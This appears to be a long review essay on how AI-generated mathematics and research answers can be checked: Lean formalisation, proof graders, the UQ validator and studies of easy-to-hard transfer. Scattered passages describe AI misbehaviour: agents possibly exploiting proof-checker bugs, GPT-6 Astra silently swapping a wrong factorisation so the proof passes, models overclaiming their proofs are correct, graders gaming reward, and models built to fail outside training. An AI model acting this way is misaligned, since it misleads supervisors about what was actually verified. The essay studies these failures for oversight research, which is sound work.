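Buzzard illustrates the problem using Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and people would notice the mistake only when nobody could prove the statement.

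A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both greater than 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, and the kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof that established nothing about Fermat's equation.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's. Xena reports that, of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had published whatever code it had, and had not claimed that the code in these cases stated the main theorem. By mid-November, nobody had systematically checked the whole collection against Buzzard's four questions, though Buzzard had no reason to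 expect failures.

Checking a statement can be a large job, because its meaning depends on the definitions it uses. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. Presumably a wrong definition would have made such a precise list false, and therefore unprovable. This evidence is indirect, and it would not help with a theorem that a wrong definition could make easier to prove.

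The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, was a much better case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof produced with Claude as 17 million lines of Lean code. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so nobody had to trust a definition written by the model. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.

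Buzzard's fourth question had become more pressing during the year. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that people wondered whether an agent told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner has never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The defence is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people. For the Riemann hypothesis, these included two checkers with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Another checker, nanoda, checked the whole export in under 28 minutes (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

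Formal checking now also extends beyond famous problems. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

### A true theorem with a wrong explanation

A formal proof can settle whether a theorem is true without giving people an explanation. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

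When there is a readable paper, a formal proof may not vouch for it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a simple exercise. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, whereas p(0) = 1. The model quietly replaced it with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a Lean proof that passed. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that Lean had approved the original argument.

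The same thing happens in research. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. In one lemma, the paper controls a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the closest Lean theorem uses five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the formal proof shows the theorem is true but doesn't show that the written argument is valid, so the paper still needs peer review. They do not say that the paper is wrong.

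Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect translator for every text, but it doesn't settle whether a particular paper can be translated correctly. They found the mismatches in OpenAI's paper by comparing the two versions. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to the lemma, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes.

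If a developer rewarded a model whenever its Lean code passed, the model would learn to prove theorems. But the reward wouldn't train it to describe the same proof in the accompanying prose, so someone would still have to check the prose.

### Graders for proofs in ordinary language

Shao and colleagues trained a model to look for faults in ordinary written proofs without seeing a reference solution, and DeepSeekMath-V2 relies on it as a grader.

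The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scored 0. The grader reads a proof, lists its faults and gives its own score s′. If the mathematicians' score is s, the grader earns

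1 − |s′ − s|

Under this reward, a grader that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if it has invented the faults it lists. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, using mathematicians' marks for the first grader's reports. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's mark, which runs from 0 to 1. The average mark rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's scores remained as accurate as before. However, the second grader's marks were used both to train the first grader and to measure its improvement, so some of the gain could come from the first grader learning to write reports that the second grader marks highly.

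The two graders then trained a model to write proofs. After each proof, the writer had to assess its own work in the same format. Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score for it, and m is the mark for the self-assessment:

Reward = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

The table shows the rewards when the self-assessment gets full marks in other respects, so that m = 1.

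| Grader's verdict on the proof | Writer's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | Rigorous | 1.00 |
| Rigorous | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Small errors | Small errors | 0.62 |
| Small errors | Rigorous | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Rigorous | 0.00 |

The writer gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting that its proof failed and nothing for claiming that a failed proof is correct. It gets far more for repairing the proof, so it does best by looking for mistakes and fixing them before it submits. Before this training, the writer tended to declare its proofs correct even when the grader could easily find flaws.

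As the proofs improved, their remaining faults became harder to spot, and mathematicians took longer to score them. For the last two rounds of training, a program took over the scoring. It collected many independent reports on each proof and had the second grader vote on any report that alleged a fault. If enough of the harshest reports survived the vote, the proof got the score they gave. If no alleged fault survived, it got 1. The program discarded unclear cases or sent them to people. This method relies on the fact that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it.

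Repeating the search helps a great deal when the grader has some chance of seeing the flaw. If each report has an independent 10% chance of catching it, 64 reports will all miss it only about once in 850 attempts. But if the flaw depends on a misconception that the grader always shares, 64 reports are no better than one.

On the hardest problems, the model kept a pool of candidate proofs and refined them until one passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the best proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, compared with the best human score of 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own attempts, which may be more useful to a supervisor than another correct proof.

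These are strong results, but competition problems have short solutions, and mathematicians agree on how to mark them. A research proof may run to hundreds of pages and rest on literature that few people know. A recent case suggests that models can also find faults in proofs that long. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a general form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after the draft went online, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of various AI models.

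Anyone can confirm a reported gap in a proof by looking at it. But a report of no faults is only as reliable as the grader's record of finding them, and that record is hard to establish for kinds of proof that nobody has marked before.

### Unsolved questions outside mathematics

Most fields have nothing like the standard of a rigorous proof, so a grader must rely on looser signs that an answer is right. *UQ* tested how reliable these signs are. Its 500 questions come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where each had gone unanswered for at least two years despite many readers and votes. Models and then people filtered about three million questions, removing those that were vague, easy or a matter of taste. Most of the remaining questions concern science or technology, but some are about history or identifying a half-remembered novel.

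The main validator puts each answer through three stages:

1. A model reads only the answer, guesses what question it was meant to answer, and compares the guess with the real question.
2. The model looks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic.
3. The model judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

The model repeats each check three times, and an answer has to pass every time. The researchers tested this on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test with known answers. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that the validator accepted.

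| Validator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked simply whether the answer is right | 13% | 91% |
| OpenAI's o3, asked the same | 21% | 78% |
| o3, three stages with each check made once | 24% | 42% |
| o3, three stages with each check made three times | 31% | 34% |
| o3, three stages with each check made five times | 26% | 25% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 40% | 25% |

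Only about 13% of the answers were right, and Claude's simple verdict was no more precise than accepting every answer. The layered checks did much better, but even with the best validator, most of the accepted answers were wrong, and it rejected three quarters of the right ones. Making the checks stricter helped only up to a point. Models also tended to overrate their own answers and those of models from the same company, but the layered o3 validator largely removed this bias.

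On the unsolved questions themselves, the ten correct answers among the 91 that experts checked amount to 11%. That is far below 31%, but the validator need not have got any worse. The figures in the table imply that the o3 validator with three repeats accepts about 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones. If a share π of all answers is right, the precision will be

0.34π / (0.34π + 0.11(1 − π))

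This comes to about 31% when π is 13%, but only about 11% when π is 4%. The same validator therefore becomes less trustworthy as questions get harder, simply because there are fewer right answers to find. A supervisor who doesn't know π can't tell how far to trust an acceptance.

Many of the wrong answers that passed validation cited nonexistent references. Anyone can look up a reference without knowing the answer to the question, so a validator that traced every citation would presumably have caught many of these answers.

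Expert attention is the main constraint. UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* lists ten solved questions and only nine models. GPT-5's answers had passed validation on 88 questions (17.6%), but experts had not confirmed any of them. The list excludes the newest models, so it is a poor guide to what AI can now solve, but it does show how easily a backlog builds up when models write answers and volunteers check them.

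Some questions on such lists may also have been answered already. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a collection of unsolved biomedical questions, checks for this by gathering current clinical trial records and later papers that cite each question's source. A model then decides from this evidence alone whether the question is still open. In a random sample of 200 questions, the check changed the status of 56.5%. It makes sense to search for later evidence first with any supposedly unanswerable question, because the search sometimes finds an answer.

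### Arguments with neither proofs nor experiments

Experiments can in principle settle biomedical questions, but the conceptual research that Carlsmith describes is more like philosophy or futurism, which can't rely on experiments or mathematical proofs. If a model argued that a digital copy of a person has the same rights as the original, no measurement could show that it was wrong, and no proof checker could check the argument as people ordinarily write it. Nobody could say how often reviewers of such arguments are right.

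Supervisors can still check much of such an argument by separating its factual premises from its moral ones, as they can with arguments about AI risk. For example, someone might argue that any creature that can suffer deserves moral consideration, that fish can suffer, and that fish therefore deserve moral consideration. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, and biologists could gather evidence on whether fish suffer. Reviewers would then know that only the first premise was left to judge by reflection.

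Separating the claims also shows how much an argument depends on its premises. If a valid argument needs five premises, each with an independent 80% chance of being true, there is only a 33% chance that they all are. This is easier to see when a model lists its premises than in a flowing essay, which can hide it. But formalising the argument takes judgement. "Suffer" may mean different things in the moral and biological premises, and Lean would not detect the difference if the translator had used the same symbol for both. This is the same problem as matching the statement to the question, but here there is no equivalent of Mathlib, where experts have agreed on the definitions.

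Another reply to Carlsmith is that people can often recognise a refutation even when they cannot recognise the truth. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Most philosophers soon accepted, without an experiment or a formal proof, that the view failed, but they still have not agreed on a replacement. This kind of checking removes bad answers much more reliably than it confirms good ones, so it would be more useful for training a model to raise objections than for training one to reach conclusions.

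A developer could also train graders on expert opinion, as Shao and colleagues did in mathematics. Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated conceptual arguments could be used for this. But when two mathematicians disagree about a proof, one can usually point to the faulty step and the other will concede. Philosophers who rate an argument differently may both stand by their ratings after a long discussion, and machine learning reviewers disagree about many papers even though they have experiments to go on. A grader that predicted the ratings perfectly might therefore have learned to find faults, or only to reproduce the raters' tastes.

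Separating the premises is the strongest of these replies, because it doesn't depend on trusting anyone's overall impression of an argument.

### Finding the limit

Researchers could measure where checking stops working by testing whether graders find faults that experts acknowledge. One team of experts would write objections to a set of mathematical, empirical and philosophical arguments. After an exchange of replies, the arguments' authors and a panel of outside experts would say whether each objection succeeds. An author's concession is especially good evidence that an objection succeeds, because authors have strong reasons to resist. Graders would look for faults in the same arguments without seeing the objections.

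The rate of concession in each field would show how far that field has a shared standard for checking arguments. If philosophers conceded most of the objections that outsiders found convincing, a grader could learn from those cases much as DeepSeekMath-V2's grader learned from marked proofs. If they conceded almost none, high agreement between a grader and its raters would mean little. The share of conceded faults that the graders caught would show how far to trust a report that found no faults.

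Mathematics could supply a first batch of natural errors, since OpenAI's release included three withdrawn manuscripts and 14 repaired ones. With only 17 cases, though, a grader that caught half of the errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The grader would also have to work from the original versions, without seeing the corrections. For conceptual arguments, researchers would need to collect several hundred conceded objections, and the limited time of the experts who could supply them already slows the checking of unsolved questions.

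## Do methods that work on answered questions work on unanswered ones?

Where nobody can check an argument step by step, a supervisor has to rely on a method's record on other tasks, almost all of them questions whose answers somebody knew. Suppose a method has worked on all 20 stand-in tasks it was tried on. If the next task were a random draw from the same pool, the supervisor could be 95% confident that the method fails on less than 14% of the pool. But unanswered questions are not a random draw, because whatever has stopped people from answering them may also make the method fail.

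The stand-in may be easier than the real task. The model may also have read about it in training, and so know the answer or at least what a good answer looks like. Or the method may depend on some feature that the stand-in has and the real task lacks. Canavan and colleagues found a risk of this kind when they had models label which online comments were sexually explicit. With every method except one, the labels matched the toxic comments about as well as the explicit ones, or better. On a stand-in where toxic comments were usually explicit too, those labels would have looked right.

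On a real task, developers would have no warning of such a failure, because nobody has the labels that would reveal it. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses one of these methods to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to find out that its agents' weak-supervision method gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

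### The optimistic results of 2024

Most of the direct evidence concerns easy-to-hard generalisation, in which researchers train a model on easy questions with known answers and test it on harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used four sets of science, mathematics and trivia questions. They sorted the questions by measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. In the main experiments they showed Llama-2, a 70-billion-parameter model, eight or ten examples that were either all easy or all hard, then tested it on hard questions. They called their measure the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

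SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is the model's score on the hard questions when given easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If the model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the SGR is 80%. Unlike the PGR used for weak supervision, the SGR excludes what the model could already do without examples.

Easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. They recovered less when they were much easier than the test questions. On college-level science and mathematics questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Easy examples could even work better than hard ones when people labelled them more reliably. In one test, this happened once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

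Ten third-grade questions cannot teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues concluded that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has. This is encouraging for questions whose answers the model already knows, but it is weak evidence about questions that require a discovery. Hase and colleagues acknowledged that the results might not extend to unsolved scientific questions, and they could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions during training.

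Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) came closer to supervising explanations in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, because they trained models to grade solutions as well as write them. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. The easiest three levels came with solutions and answers, and the hardest two with only questions. A 34-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions from the easiest three levels solved 32.2% of a test covering all five, compared with 35.4% for one trained on every level.

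Sun and colleagues got better results from graders, which they trained on easy problems to score each step of a solution. They used the scores to choose among many attempts at each problem. With 1,024 attempts, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% accuracy, compared with at most 46.0% for a majority vote over 256 attempts. The graders improved results on the hard problems in particular. The researchers reason that judging a solution is easier than writing one, and that a grader can check a long solution one step at a time. On an open question, a grader would help only if the solution's steps resembled steps it was trained on.

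### Wider gaps in difficulty

The later evidence is less favourable. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured how hard questions are for models instead of relying on people's ideas of difficulty. For each of six benchmarks, they collected the right and wrong answers of more than 4,000 language models. They then applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers together. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

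P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

If the model's ability equals the difficulty, it has a 50% chance of success. That chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. The gains shrank as the test questions got further in difficulty from the training questions, and some models ended up worse than before training. On the academic test MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby groups but quickly got worse in the harder half. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

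The results conflict with those of 2024 less than they seem to, because the studies define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty correlated only weakly with what models find hard. In one set of mathematics problems, the correlation between difficulty for models and number of reasoning steps was −0.08. Both kinds of difficulty matter to a supervisor, because trusted labels run out on questions that people find hard, while whether a model has any knowledge to draw out depends on what the model finds hard.

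Some of the damage may also have come from the training itself. Each group was a tenth of a benchmark, which for the smaller benchmarks is only about 75 to 130 questions. The researchers trained on each group five times over, starting from models already tuned to follow instructions. The hardest groups may also contain questions with wrong answer keys, since good models would appear to fail those.

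A supervisor cannot use item response theory to measure how much an unanswered question differs in difficulty from the training questions, because the calculation requires knowing which responses were right. Human measures such as grade level don't require an answer key, but they are poor predictors of how hard a question will be for a model.

Reinforcement learning seems to carry over to harder problems better than imitation does. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on simpler planning problems improved results on harder ones with every method tried except ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did best. But training on hard tasks may help more than training on easy ones. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), a three-billion-parameter agent in a simulated household scored 8.7 points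 higher after training on hard tasks than after training on easy ones. In most cases, the best results came from training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards, but a supervisor of open questions could train only on the easy ones.

Variety in the difficulty of practice problems also matters. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested a method in which a model learns from a teacher model's feedback on its own attempts. Models that practised only on very easy or very hard mathematics problems generally did worse than those that practised on a mixture.

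Training only on easy problems can also narrow what a model can solve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) counts a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts is right. By this measure, training on easy problems made models worse, while training on hard ones let them solve steadily more problems that they couldn't solve before, though they gradually lost the ability to solve some easy ones. On an open research problem, one correct attempt in 128 could be very valuable if someone could recognise it. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would not notice that such attempts had become rarer.

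### From mathematics to open-ended questions

Developers have many mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. If training models on these problems improved their reasoning in general, developers might not need answer keys in other fields.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by an average of 3.2 points in the others. Changes outside the training domains varied widely between models, from −28 to +24 points. Models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 points on tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact checking.

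Because these models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained separate copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from one of three domains. Mathematics training improved scores in mathematics and code but lowered them on the group of legal, financial and medical tests. With a different starting model, mathematics training raised the average score outside mathematics by 1.4 points. The starting models had only 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so they may have lacked the facts needed for medicine or law, and practice at reasoning cannot supply those facts. All the tests had answer keys, so the study measures transfer between fields, not transfer to questions without known answers.

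Other results are mixed. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite for code. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) points to DeepSeek-R1, which writes fiction and other creative work very well although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning tasks. But DeepSeek-R1 had other training too, so we can't tell how much of its writing ability came from mathematics.

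Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest experiment on open-ended tasks in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a program that checked final answers or from a reward model that had learned from human preferences and never saw a correct answer. The last two columns of the table give the share of open-ended conversations in which a judge model preferred the trained model's reply to a reference reply.

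| Training | Mathematics test | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Some benefit carries over. Mathematics training with an answer checker greatly improved the model's conversation, though much less than chat training did. A model trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2, so more checkable data did not close the gap. Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. Both kinds of training may be drawing out abilities the model already had, which would fit the finding that 1,000 prompts produced most of the gains on checkable tasks.

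The conversation scores measure which replies a judge model prefers, and a reward model trained on human preferences may favor the same kinds of replies. Chat training still led 77.0% to 62.8% on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting, but a polished wrong answer could still win. The experiment therefore shows that mathematics training can produce replies that judge models prefer, but not that it makes answers sounder when nobody can check them.

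### Why transfer is hard to measure

Bowkis and colleagues describe the underlying problem in terms of a training proxy, a task that is easier to train for than the task the developer cares about. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. The proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, and the developer can grade those predictions.

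The proxy might work, because a model that predicts the evaluations well may have learned what makes models honest. But it may have learned only how models behave during those evaluations. If the evaluations measure honesty badly, training on them will teach the wrong thing. To check whether the proxy worked, the developer would have to grade the experiments the model designs, but they chose a proxy because nobody could do this reliably.

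Suppose two models each predict 90% of the evaluation results correctly. One has learned what causes dishonesty, and the other has learned which wordings tend to produce honest answers in published tests. Their training scores are identical, so more scores of the same kind won't distinguish them. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes models built to succeed in training and then fail outside it in ways the researchers can control. In one demonstration, the model failed on tasks that training did not cover, and in another it failed when the apparent date changed. Because these models are artificial, they show that such failures are possible but not that they are common.

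Research prediction is a more natural example of a proxy. Mule and colleagues' small models lost most of their lead over GPT-5 outside their own field, and the researchers could detect this loss only because the other fields also had published results.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict which proxies will work, or find a better way to mark the true task, perhaps through debate. With better marks, the developer could train on the true task directly, but if those marks are expensive, it could still make sense to train on the proxy and use them only to check the result.

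A model also has to keep its skill when it moves from training to real use. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this because developers can keep training the model on the tasks it is given in use.

### The optimistic reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the problem is shrinking. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he said that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He compared this to early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, but GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had specifically trained it to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by roughly fitting a line. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize similarly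 as developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

Dario Amodei was almost certain that this would work, but he had one fundamental doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. If progress fell short, he thought, models would master every verifiable task and many others, but not all. A commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, mostly agrees, but adds that models tend to do less well on tasks unlike those they trained on. It also notes that many hard tasks contain parts that someone can verify.

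Bowkis and colleagues answer that the successes so far involve tasks people can judge. Writing has no answer key, but readers can usually tell good prose from bad, so developers can train models on readers' feedback. Bowkis and colleagues think this is a better explanation for models' writing skill than transfer from mathematics. Such feedback doesn't help where human judgement is systematically wrong.

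The experiment by Yin, Fu and colleagues partly supports both sides. Mathematics training improved conversation without any feedback on conversation, as Amodei's view predicts, but about half the possible gain on AlpacaEval 2 came only with feedback on open-ended replies. The more serious weakness in the optimistic case is that people can see a skill carry over only if they have some way to judge the result. Success on tasks that people can judge is a reason for hope about other tasks, but it can't show how far the skill extends.

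### Tests that could measure transfer

Bowkis and colleagues propose training models on different proxies, then comparing the models on research projects finished after their training data ends. Researchers could use older, weaker models to get more such projects. They could also give an agent the notes and code from a project's early stages, ask it to continue, and compare its progress with the original team's. These tests could show which proxies help with questions that were open when the model's training data ended.

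Tests that use open questions can be scored only on the ones that researchers later settle. If a method works on 80% of the questions that people settle within two years and 40% of an equal number that they do not, its measured success rate will be 80%, but its true rate across both groups will be 60%. Results from weaker models also might not hold for stronger ones. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the gap between gains inside and outside the training domain tended to grow with model size.

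Sandwiching, in which experts mark work that non-experts have supervised, would test whether a model's skill can extend beyond the ability of its supervisors. Non-experts could train a model on questions within their ability, and experts could then mark its answers to harder ones. Repeating the test with school pupils, graduates and specialists as supervisors would show whether transfer weakens steadily or suddenly stops. But the test could not show what happens where the experts are wrong.

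Long-range forecasts can be graded without experts, by checking them against what happens. Paleka and colleagues have released a set of consistency questions about events that resolve by 2028. Researchers can score models for consistency now and compare those scores with the models' accuracy later. This would test whether contradictions still correlate with bad forecasts when the answers are years away and the models cannot have read the outcomes.

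The test will need more forecasters than the dozen or so in the earlier study. With twelve, a measured correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.88. With fifty, the range narrows to about 0.41 to 0.77. Researchers should therefore record forecasts and rationales from many different models before the events happen. They could then also check whether rubric scores or a judge's approval predicted accuracy over the same period.

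For questions that nobody will ever settle, a developer would need the kind of theory that Bowkis and colleagues describe. They suggest looking for it in learning theory and in studies of models' internal workings, but list both as problems for future research.
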